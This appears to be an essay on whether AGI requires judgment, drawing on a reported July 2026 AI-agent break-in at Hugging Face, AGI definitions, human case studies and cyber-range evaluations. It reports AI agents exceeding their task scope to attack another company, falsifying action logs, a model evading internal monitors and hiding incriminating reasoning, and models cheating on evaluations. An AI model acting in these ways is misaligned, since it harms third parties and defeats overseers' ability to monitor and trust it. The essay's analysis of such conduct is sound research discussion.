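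Morris and colleagues did not list judgment as a requirement, but they wanted tasks with real value to people, and many such tasks require judgment to do well. Running a hospital ward, for example, requires foreseeing consequences and knowing who may authorise what. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a general system must also manage metacognitive tasks, such as learning new skills. Noticing that a task is impossible and asking for help might reasonably count as another such task. These definitions therefore imply judgment to the extent that the chosen tasks need it. Morris and colleagues also declined to make deployment a criterion, because legal, ethical or safety concerns might keep a capable system off the market, so their definition seems to allow for an AGI that is too reckless to release.

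*Levels of AGI* grades capabilities and not the processes behind them. Anyone persuaded by Ned Block's thought experiment, in which a machine holds a conversation by looking up stored replies, would think this a mistake. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) notes that the definition could include processes later if researchers learn to measure what happens inside models. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object to having only two categories, "narrow" and "general", and *Defining AI Agents* reports that they propose five levels of generality instead. On a graded scale, poor judgment in some kinds of work would lower a system's level of generality without disqualifying it altogether.

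Other researchers define general intelligence by comparison with human cognition. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up, classifies the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, requires an AGI to have "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores AI systems on ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, including general knowledge, working memory and speed, and weights them equally. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent overall and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, and both scored zero for storing long-term memories. Both models are now old, so the scores illustrate the method better than they reflect the current state of AI.

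Several of the ten abilities include parts of judgment, but none is ethical judgment or respect for permission. On-the-spot reasoning includes planning and theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think, which an intruder needs to anticipate detection. Common sense includes knowing what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete. The part closest to restraint is in long-term memory, and involves applying particular rules or corrections "consistently and unprompted over time". But this tests memory, and an agent that remembers a rule, writes it down and breaks it doesn't have a memory problem.

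Adding judgment as an eleventh ability might not change much. A system with full marks on the other ten and none for judgment would still average 91 per cent, though this is short of the full score that AGI requires. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues for combining scores in ways that give severe weaknesses more influence, because an extreme deficiency in one ability usually impairs how a person functions overall. The same system would score zero under a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root. Recklessness would then be very strong evidence against general intelligence, but only if judgment were counted among the abilities.

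OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether this requires judgment depends on what "outperform" covers. Suppose companies pay £20,000 a job for an AI system to test their security. It finds more flaws than any human tester, but in one job in a hundred it breaks into some other company and does £5 million of damage. The damage averages £50,000 a job, so the service does more harm than good. If performance takes account of such costs, outperforming humans at jobs like this one requires judgment. But a system could fail at all of these jobs and still qualify as AGI, because it only has to outperform humans at "most" work.

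The charter also commits OpenAI to trying to build "safe and beneficial AGI", which suggests that it does not treat AGI as safe by definition. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) kept the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but did not define the term again.

The argument that recklessness shows a lack of general intelligence is strongest under a definition by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* quotes him as requiring "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". A human security tester who finds that an exercise is impossible very rarely responds by stealing from another company. If reliability includes that kind of dependability, the July agents were well below the human standard. But Marcus might have meant only getting the right answer consistently, in which case recklessness matters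 much less.

### Recent arguments that something is missing

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel prize in 2024, blames training. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, October 2026), he argues that AI companies use reinforcement learning to push one large model towards a series of narrow targets, such as test scores and task completion. Each round adjusts the whole model, so it may gain an ability while getting worse in ways nobody can foresee. He calls the result "distorted intelligence" and compares it to a car with an impressive engine whose steering and brakes don't work. He concedes that the models are too opaque for anyone to be sure.

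The July agents had some ability to direct their actions. They got past one obstacle after another towards what they took to be the goal, and Legg and Hutter's measure gives credit for that. They were much worse at stopping, but the measure gives credit for stopping only where it earns reward. Acemoglu would presumably answer that capability is of little use on its own, and that a system that cannot stop is as bad as a car without brakes. He is right if AGI means a system that people can rely on for valuable work. But if it means the ability to learn and solve problems, he has described a dangerous use of that ability without showing that it is missing. Anthropic's explanation of break-ins by its own models, which he cites, includes "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task", but most of the definitions measure what a system can do rather than what it is willing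 to do.

Acemoglu also suspects that models will become more likely to malfunction as people demand more of them. There is a little evidence against this. After the July attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI was testing its own product for a fault it already knew about, and a model that behaves well in this test might still overstep elsewhere.

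A September 2026 essay in Social Europe defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and proposes testing for it by asking whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. On this view, the July agents showed no agency, because they went to extraordinary lengths to complete even the impossible tasks. Real agents, the essay argues, would have questioned the tasks or broken out simply to be free. It concludes that the attack was a case of sophisticated instruments running out of control, not a sign of AGI.

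The author acknowledges that people also carry out absurd orders, but answers that people can refuse. On this view, a person who obeys a bad order has to overcome their own judgment or discomfort, while these systems have nothing to overcome. But one agent wrote that the attack was out of scope before deciding to continue, so it seems to have had some consideration against the attack and set it aside. A few agents refused to take part, which the author attributes to random variation because the same model refused in some runs and joined in others. But people are inconsistent too, and we don't usually conclude that they have no values. The author also assumes that a real agent would want its freedom. If nearly any goal can go with nearly any level of intelligence, as Bostrom argued, an intelligent system might want only flags.

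Even if the author is right about agency, the agents would lack general intelligence only on a definition that requires them to set their own goals, and few definitions do. In Legg and Hutter's definition, the goal is set from outside, and the agent maximises reward. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to discover what to aim for, but the designers have already decided what counts as winning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares AGI verdicts under different definitions, finds that definitions based on human mental tests, like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, leave out autonomous agency. OpenAI's phrase "highly autonomous" could be an exception, but it more naturally means working without supervision, which the July agents did.

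*A Matter of Time* (2026) is closer to the essay's view and extends Chollet's measure to living things. The extended measure divides the competence a system gains by the data, energy, development and time required, and counts that competence only while the system keeps itself going. By this standard, a modest learner that maintains itself may be more of an agent than a highly capable machine whose tasks come from outside. But the measure ranks biological agency, so a system could score low on it and still be very good at solving problems.

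Two other writers would add values to the definition. A chief executive who also researches AGI, writing on Mondaq in September 2026, distinguishes four thresholds: reasoning, acting in the world, having inner experience, and "normative intelligence", the ability to exhibit social, cultural and moral behaviour. The executive thinks that AI has passed the first and made no progress towards the fourth. Geudens (2026), in *AGI is missing two kinds of intelligence*, argues that a system is not fully general if it can revise its plans but not its premises. He wants AGI to include the ability to correct its own picture of the world and to recognise that a goal it has been given is incoherent, destructive or not worth pursuing.

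If general intelligence includes either writer's normative requirement, a system with no grasp of legitimacy is not generally intelligent, and it is correct to infer this from its recklessness. The Mondaq scheme at least makes clear which property is missing. But it ranks each threshold above the one before, which is doubtful, because many people who reason poorly treat others well. The verdict of no progress is also too strong for a threshold about behaviour, since the agents that stayed out of the July attack behaved better than those that joined it, whatever was going on inside them.

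Geudens' criterion deals mainly with whether a goal is ethically acceptable, not with whether anyone has permitted it. A system that examined the rule limiting its scope, decided it was foolish and broke into Hugging Face for what it considered a better cause would be exercising the freedom he asks for. He could reply that a system with good values would see why other people's permission matters. That is reasonable, but it requires the system to have good values as well as the ability to re-examine them. A test of normative generality would also need examiners who agreed on the answers, and Geudens himself observes that people still disagree about morality.

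### Who called GPT-6 Astra AGI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), however, reported that he had told journalists that Astra did meet it. Three days after the briefing, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, also declared that AGI had arrived, according to the Mondaq article.

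Brockman's reasons were about capability. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that Brockman connected the start of the AGI era with Astra's ability to operate a computer as a person would. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he described AGI as a system that can learn from its users and adapt to their needs, which is close to Chollet's idea. He was vague about the date, but thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

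In the same interview, Brockman said that human judgment, oversight and control must continue "forever". That is consistent with saying that AGI has arrived only if AGI does not have to be trustworthy on its own. On the launch page, OpenAI told customers that they could delegate with "greater confidence in Astra's judgment", and Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, told Axios that the company had taken care to teach the model to stay within what users intended. Brockman did not offer these reasons to trust the product as reasons to call it AGI.

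ARC Prize declined to endorse the claim that Astra is AGI, although Astra had done far better than earlier models on ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9 per cent with a more elaborate one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes the foundation as "not claiming that it is AGI" and its co-founder Mike Knoop as writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Knoop objected to the lack of evidence, whereas judgment was one of the Mondaq article's reasons for accepting the AGI label only for reasoning.

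Scores have since risen further. By late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent. These results weaken the argument that the models lack general intelligence because they cannot handle unfamiliar problems. They do not affect the argument that the models lack it because they lack judgment, since a player in ARC-AGI-3 never has to consider whether a move is permitted.

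## People who have skill or intelligence but poor judgment

The definitions leave it partly a matter of choice whether general intelligence includes judgment. People are the one case that everybody accepts as generally intelligent, and some intelligent people clearly lack judgment, at least in part. For example, a gifted student carried out one of the best-known intrusions in history and misjudged it badly.

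### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It got into computers by exploiting flaws in two common programs, guessing passwords, and using a feature that let users on some machines log in to others without a password. On each machine, it searched for the names of other machines to attack.

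Morris has given more than one account of why he released the worm. At his trial, he testified that he wanted to see how widely a program of his could spread (Los Angeles Times, *Student Tells How ‘Worm’ Went Wild*, 1990). When he apologised in 2008, he said he had been trying to estimate the size of the Internet (Computer History Museum, *Robert T. Morris*). Neither aim required damage. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) notes that the worm contained no destructive commands, but also no way of stopping it. Spafford was puzzled that so many people claimed to know Morris's intent from the program's behaviour.

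According to the Second Circuit's appeal judgment, *United States v. Morris* (1991), Morris foresaw that several copies of his worm on one computer would slow the machine, make the worm easier to detect and eventually cause a crash. He therefore programmed the worm to check whether each computer already held a copy and, if so, leave it alone. But other programmers could protect their computers by making them falsely report a copy, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one.

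Morris's choice of one in seven was far too often. Suppose that each copy tries ten computers an hour and that all of them are already infected. Each copy ignores about one answer in seven, so it creates more than one extra copy an hour. The extra copies do the same, so the total more than doubles every hour. If Morris had chosen one in a thousand, the total would have taken about three days to double, giving people time to respond. Steven Bellovin, a computer security researcher, says in Computerwoche's *Where is Robert Morris now* that Morris "didn't do the arithmetic right on the exponential growth".

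After releasing the worm, Morris went out to dinner. When he came back about three hours later, Cornell's computer was responding slowly. He thought of sending a second worm to destroy the first, but decided against it after seeing how unpredictable the first one was. A friend at Harvard posted anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the instructions took more than a day to spread because so many computers and connections were overloaded.

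The usual estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the Internet at the time. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found that this was little more than a guess, made by applying an estimated infection rate of 10 per cent at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly put the total between 1,000 and 3,000. Spafford's figure of less than 5 per cent of machines fits the lower estimate better.

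In 1990 a jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Morris appealed, arguing that the government had to prove he meant to cause a loss. The Second Circuit ruled that the law at the time required intent only for the unauthorised access, not for the damage that followed.

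Whether Morris foresaw the harm and whether he recognised that he lacked permission are similarly separate questions. He foresaw the kind of harm that the worm might do but badly underestimated how fast it would happen. He had little excuse for not recognising that he lacked permission. He admitted at trial that he had decoded other people's passwords without permission, and a Cornell commission found that he had received a copy of his department's policies against computer abuse, according to Comer (1989), in *a nice summary of the Cornell report*. He released the worm from a machine at MIT to hide its connection with Cornell, but his precaution against its removal helped to cause the overload that gave it away. The case therefore combines effects that he did not foresee, or at least badly underestimated, with a failure to hold back even though he recognised that he lacked permission.

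*Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (Meredith, 1989) reports that the commission called Morris's release of the worm "a juvenile act that ignored the clear potential consequences". The commission did not suggest that Morris was unintelligent, and he later became a professor at MIT. However, it also thought the act was out of character. One bad decision shows that an intelligent person can misjudge something important, but not that someone can be intelligent while having poor judgment most of the time.

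### A patient who could say what to do

Better evidence on that point comes from a man neurologists call EVR. Until he was 35, he was "prudent and responsible" at home and at work (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017). Surgery to remove a brain tumour then damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes.

Eslinger and Damasio (1985), in *Severe disturbance of higher cognition after bilateral frontal lobe ablation*, described the life of EVR, an accountant, after the operation. Against advice, he put his savings into a business with a partner of doubtful reputation and went bankrupt. He lost a series of jobs because he was late and disorganised. His marriage ended, and he soon remarried, also against advice, and divorced again two years later. He could spend hours comparing the menus and seating plans of several restaurants, and driving past to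 see how busy they were, and still not choose where to eat.

Yet his IQ was around 130, higher than about 97 per cent of people. His memory was excellent, and he did well on a sorting test that often detects damage to the frontal lobes. People thought he was malingering because he seemed too capable to be failing so badly.

EVR seems to have kept his knowledge of how people behave, which an IQ test would not measure. Saver and Damasio (1991), in *Preserved access and processing of social knowledge*, gave him five tests of it, and he did as well as healthy people or better on all of them. Four tests asked him to think of different ways out of awkward social situations, describe the likely consequences of an action, plan the steps towards a social goal and predict how cartoon stories would end. The fifth gave him moral dilemmas, such as whether a man should save his dying wife by stealing a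 drug he cannot afford, and scored his reasoning, which was fairly advanced. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio described a patient called Elliot, who appears to be the same man. After listing plenty of workable options in one session, Elliot said he still wouldn't know what to do.

A card game captured some of what the interviews missed. Players choose cards from four packs. Two packs pay $100 a card but carry hidden fines of $1,250 per ten cards, for a net loss of $250. The other two pay only $50 a card but carry fines of $250 per ten cards, for a net gain of $250. Healthy players learn to prefer the lower-paying packs, and they begin to sweat slightly before they choose, as *Impaired social response reversal* (2000) describes. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994), in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, found that EVR and similar patients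 kept returning to the packs that lost them money. In a follow-up experiment three years later, three of six patients could explain which packs were bad but still chose them.

Damasio argues that emotional signals from the body normally steer people away from bad options before they have finished reasoning, and that these patients don't get the signals. But the patients may instead be slow to unlearn a preference, rather than indifferent to the future. The losing packs start with a run of large gains, so players have to give up an early preference for them. In *Different underlying impairments in decision-making*, Fellows and Farah (2005) rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, and patients with this kind of damage then played about as well as healthy people.

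Some researchers doubt that such patients keep all their social knowledge. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) compared 20 patients with damage in this region, 9 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes and 23 healthy volunteers. Only the first group did worse than the volunteers at interpreting other people's nonverbal expressions of emotion. Saver and Damasio had tested one man, EVR, mostly on problems presented in words, so he could have understood a written account of a quarrel but still missed a colleague's warning look.

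Still, he could often say what a sensible person would do and then not do it. An AI agent would look rather similar if it gave a sound answer about permissions in an interview and ignored them during a task.

### Psychopathy and knowing right from wrong

EVR mainly damaged his own life, whereas people with psychopathy damage other people's lives, which makes them more like an intruder who disregards the owner of a computer. Psychologists usually measure psychopathy with a checklist of twenty traits and behaviours, including callousness, impulsiveness and lying, which they score from an interview and the person's records. Scores are only weakly related to IQ. Researchers disagree about whether people with high scores fail to recognise that an act is wrong, or recognise it and don't care.

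Blair (1995), in *A cognitive developmental approach to morality*, tested whether ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders distinguished moral rules, such as not hitting another child, from conventional ones, such as not talking in class. One test is to ask whether the act would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Most people, including young children, answer that permission makes talking acceptable but not hitting. The non-psychopathic offenders drew this distinction, but the psychopathic offenders didn't, and they were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why an act was wrong.

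The psychopathic offenders treated both hitting and talking in class as wrong even if the teacher allowed them. Blair had expected them to treat hitting as a mere breach of convention. He suggested that they were trying to show they had learned the rules. If so, the test measured how they wanted to appear as well as what they understood.

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) came to the opposite conclusion in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*. They gave moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy people. Some dilemmas involved harming a person directly, such as pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others, and some involved harm at a distance, such as diverting the trolley with a switch. All three groups judged direct harm less acceptable, and the psychopathic offenders' answers did not differ reliably from the other two groups'.

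That result is weaker than the title suggests. By a standard calculation, a study with groups of 14 and 35 has only about a one in three chance of detecting a moderate difference (half a standard deviation). The study also did not measure how much anyone cared. The offenders' records might be evidence that they cared little, but people also commit crimes because they are poor, frightened or drunk.

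Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, returned to Blair's question with 109 prisoners. They told the prisoners that half of the acts on a list were wrong even without any rule against them, and asked which ones. A prisoner could no longer seem virtuous by condemning everything. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, but IQ and some parts of the psychopathy checklist did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

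This is the most convincing of the three studies, because it is the largest and because it removed the most obvious way of gaming Blair's test. But knowing which acts other people consider wrong may be less than judging them wrong oneself, and philosophers who think that a sincere moral judgment must motivate would insist on the difference. The more intelligent prisoners also did somewhat better, which counts against separating intelligence completely from recognising legitimacy. These studies still leave room for a person of ordinary intelligence who can identify a wrong act and commits it anyway.

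### What IQ tests leave out

People without any disorder also make poor decisions despite doing well on intelligence tests. The psychologist Keith Stanovich called this "dysrationalia". In *What Intelligence Tests Miss* (2009), he argued that the tests measure how well people reason when told to, but largely don't measure whether they notice when reasoning is needed.

One of his examples is a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is not. If she is unmarried, Jack is looking at her. More than 80 per cent of people answer that there is no way to tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. Most people can work out the answer once someone tells them to consider both possibilities. Without that hint, people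 with high IQs are only slightly more likely than others to consider both.

Intelligence gives even less protection against bias towards one's own side. Stanovich and his colleague Richard West told some American students that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78 per cent wanted to ban it from American roads. They told other students the same thing about an American car in Germany, and only about 51 per cent thought the Germans should ban it. Students with high scores on university entrance tests showed as much bias as the rest.

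The gap between intelligence and rationality is smaller across many such tasks combined. *The Rationality Quotient* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2016) combined them into a long test, and total scores had a correlation of about 0.7 with cognitive ability. If both scores are normally distributed, only two or three in a hundred people with an IQ of 130 would score below average for rationality. EVR's combination of abilities is therefore possible but rare, which gives some support to the intuition that a very intelligent system should have better judgment than the agents in the July attack. However, the test measures how well people form accurate beliefs and pursue their own goals, which a thief might do perfectly, so it bears much more on foresight than on legitimacy.

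### The logic of dissociation

Neuropsychologists call it a dissociation when a person fails at one kind of task and succeeds at another. One such case is enough to refute the claim that two abilities always occur together. So if EVR has general intelligence but lacks judgment, general intelligence does not guarantee judgment.

A single case cannot show that doing well on tests and making good decisions in everyday life depend on different processes, because one may simply be harder. Suppose both use the same mental resource, and tests require 60 units of it while everyday decisions require 80. Someone left with 70 units after brain damage will pass the tests but make poor decisions in everyday life. EVR might be such a case.

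A double dissociation, in which another person shows the opposite pattern by doing badly on the tests but managing life well, makes this explanation much less likely. If the explanation were right, nobody could fail the task that takes 60 units and pass the one that takes 80, however many units they had. People with the opposite pattern do seem to exist. Some adults with mild intellectual disabilities hold steady jobs, save money and treat others considerately, though they often have help from relatives and may face simpler decisions than an accountant does. Even a clean double dissociation would not prove that there are two separate systems. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, produced one by damaging different parts of a single artificial neural network that had learned to read words.

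Neither kind of evidence can settle what should count as intelligence. Henry Molaison, an American who lost the ability to form lasting new memories after brain surgery in 1953, scored 112 on an IQ test two years later, slightly more than before the operation. Severe memory loss can therefore leave IQ intact. Hendrycks and colleagues still count long-term memory as a tenth of general intelligence, which doesn't contradict the facts about Molaison. Someone could count judgment in the same way and say that EVR lost part of his general intelligence. They could not easily say that he had none left, but inferring from a system's recklessness that it has only skill requires a claim close to that.

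### Limits of the comparison with AI

A defender of the inference can point out that none of these people lacked judgment altogether. EVR still avoided obvious dangers such as traffic, and Morris tried hard to keep his worm harmless. Their cases show only that an intelligent being can lack good judgment, not that it can lack judgment entirely. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also had some judgment, since a few of them refused to take part. The question is then how much judgment general intelligence requires, and human cases do not establish a threshold.

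A second defence is that EVR had 35 healthy years to acquire his intelligence, and judgment might be necessary for acquiring intelligence even if it is not necessary for keeping it. Neurologists' studies of two young adults who suffered similar damage before they were sixteen months old provide a partial check. Both behaved badly as they grew up, and unlike EVR they also reasoned about moral problems at the level of much younger children. Their general intellectual abilities were still normal. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that a child can develop ordinary intelligence without ordinary moral judgment.

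Even they had human brains, felt hunger and pain, and grew up among people who corrected them. That shared background makes a human test score informative. When EVR does well on a vocabulary test, a psychologist can reasonably assume that he can also recognise his kitchen and tell when it is raining, because in people these abilities nearly always go together. Nobody has comparable grounds for assuming this about a language model, which may get the same score after reading far more text than any person could, with no experience of daily life. Morris's worm was good evidence of a broad education in computing, because a student has to learn a great deal to write one. An AI agent may have acquired the same skill very differently and have different gaps.

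The causes of poor judgment may differ as well. EVR lost an ability he once had, and psychopathic offenders seem to lack an ordinary reaction to other people's distress. A model that ignores a limit may be doing what its training rewarded. The human cases show that recklessness does not prove a lack of general intelligence, but they give no reason to think any particular AI agent has the intelligence that EVR kept.

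## Measured skill at attacking and at avoiding detection

AI agents may have different gaps in ability from people, so researchers have to measure each ability separately. They have run many detailed tests of how well agents break into networks, but far fewer of whether agents anticipate detection. The best-known results come from tests that give an agent no reason to avoid being noticed.

### The Last Ones

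The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on long attacks against cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built to test attack or defence. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network, with about 20 machines spread over four sections. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that people would need 20 hours to do this.

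Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish the range. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts, while a later AISI post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gives 3 of 10. By the time of that post, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It had also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

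That summer, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published further results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They reported that four publicly released models with private weights had completed The Last Ones, and that the best of them succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, succeeded in 1 of 10.

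A model with a 45 per cent chance of finishing could easily succeed three times in one set of ten attempts and six times in the next, so luck may explain some of the improvement in Mythos Preview. Luck probably doesn't explain all of it, because the newer version also completed Cooling Tower.

The scores imply very reliable performance at each step. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need about a 96 per cent chance of completing each one to finish 3 times in 10, and about a 98 per cent chance to finish 6 times in 10. These percentages include retries within an attempt. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit.

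Shorter tasks have become too easy to separate the best models. AISI has six hacking tasks that it thinks would take an expert at least eight hours each. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens.

### What the range leaves out

The range is an easy target in some respects. AISI states that its ranges lack active defenders and defensive tools, and that a model is not penalized for actions that would trigger security alerts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* repeated this in July 2026, and the joint assessment with CAISI adds that the designers deliberately built a path through the network.

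In The Last Ones, a failed attempt at a step uses tokens but has few other consequences, so an agent can learn by trying things. Blind trial and error would still be very unlikely to complete 32 dependent steps. Completing them is therefore good evidence of some technical understanding, though it would be stronger evidence if a careless move could end the attack.

In February 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) listed poor representation of defensive monitoring among the weaknesses of capture-the-flag tests, and described an approach to building ranges that would include defensive tools. In 2026 AISI wrote that it was adding active defences, but by late October no title on its blog had announced results from a defended range.

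Skill might not carry over to defended systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) claims that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit new flaws in "many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, evaluated Astra with OpenAI and saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. These statements are compatible because a system can be well protected without being fully hardened, but together they suggest that defences still make a considerable difference.

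Models' skill has also depended on how much human writing they could learn from. In March 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, reported on models attacking a simulated company. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises the report as finding that performance fell sharply in phases for which the models had little training data, such as reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code). One would expect this drop if the skill comes partly from copying people who wrote about hacking, like the man in Ned Block's story who copies grandmasters' moves, but one would also expect it in a human student who had never taken the relevant course.

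In these tests, UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to reduce refusals, because they wanted to measure the models' maximum capability. This is sensible for judging how dangerous a model would be if someone misused it, but a high score is no evidence about whether the model would recognise an illegitimate attack. Researchers need other tests for that, such as AISI's simulations of unsanctioned supply-chain attacks.

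Some successes may not reflect the intended skill. AISI announced in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats may show considerable ingenuity, but its score is a poor measure of how well it can attack the target network.

### Noisy attacks

Security specialists call an attack noisy if it produces a lot of activity that defenders can easily spot, such as hundreds of failed logins. The NCSC said in the same March report that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. That statement predates Mythos Preview and all the completed runs of The Last Ones, so it may not describe later models.

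Researchers at Fudan University in China tested several later models in simulated company networks with some defences (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026, *AGENTCYBERRANGE*). The eight networks contained 156 machines, 113 of which were not part of the intended attack. Antivirus software blocked suspicious files on some of the networks. On others, an AI agent acted as a defender, watching for events such as repeated failed logins and reacting to them.

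The researchers tested six systems. The best, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, completed 31.7 per cent of the tasks inside the networks without hints and 46.3 per cent when told about specific weaknesses. Defences were one of its difficulties. Agents in general also wasted many steps on machines that didn't help them advance, and after taking over a company's internal wiki they failed to search it properly for passwords.

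When the antivirus software removed one of the agents' files, they could alter the file and quickly get back in. But they repeatedly set off honeypots, which are fake services set up to reveal intruders, and they left warnings in the logs. Liu and colleagues concluded that current agents still find it hard to operate with stealth and discipline, but did not report how often each system gave itself away.

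### Whether noise shows a lack of understanding

An agent might be noisy because it doesn't realise that anyone could notice, or because it has no reason to care. The instructions in the Fudan study make the second explanation quite plausible. The published example told the agent to "Iterate aggressively", compromise as many machines as it could and use as much of its 500-step budget as possible. It also stated that all actions were authorised, and it didn't mention staying unnoticed. The score depended on how many machines the agent captured, so a cautious agent might well have scored lower.

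The simulated defender complicates this. If it cut off agents that made too much noise, then noise lost them machines, and an agent with good foresight would have become quieter to score higher. Noise would then be evidence of poor foresight, whatever the agent thought about getting caught. But Liu and colleagues did not say how much the defender's reactions lowered the agents' scores. A useful test would run the same agents twice, once with their usual instructions and once with a penalty for every alert. If they became much quieter the second time, they must have had some idea of what defenders notice.

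If they stayed noisy, they might still understand detection but lack the skill to avoid it. Irregular has measured that skill separately. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 solved | 86 of 226 solved |
| Long, multi-stage attacks | 27% average success | 59% average success |
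| Short tasks: attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra was much better at attacking but hardly any better at evasion. It never solved two of the 22 short tasks. Both must have been evasion tasks, because it always succeeded at the other two kinds.

This is some evidence that motive isn't the whole explanation for noise, because evasion was presumably what earned the score in these tasks. The evidence is limited, because only some of the 22 tasks tested evasion and Irregular did not describe them. They also can't show whether a model would account for detection unprompted, since an evasion task already makes detection part of the problem.

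Astra can take an observer into account at least sometimes. According to the system card, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Evading a monitor that reads a model's reasoning is different from evading a company's security team, but both require some idea of what the observer will see.

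Many of the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face tried to falsify the record of their actions, which would make little sense unless they expected somebody to read it. A noisy intrusion is therefore weak evidence that a model has no concept of detection, especially in a test that does not penalise noise. There is better evidence that models are less skilled at hiding than at attacking, and a failure of judgment isn't needed to explain that gap.

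### Working without a flag

When a test has no flag to mark success, the agent has to decide whether a discovery matters by foreseeing what somebody could do with it. This is closer to judgment than most of what the tests measure.

In *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, the security company Wiz and Irregular gave three models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten challenges modelled on real break-ins. The models solved nine, six of them for less than a dollar per success. Each challenge had a flag, which gave the models a clear sign of success. The researchers observed that without such a sign, agents tended to report flaws that weren't there, exaggerate the severity of minor ones and struggle to tell meaningful access from noise. They did not count how often this happened.

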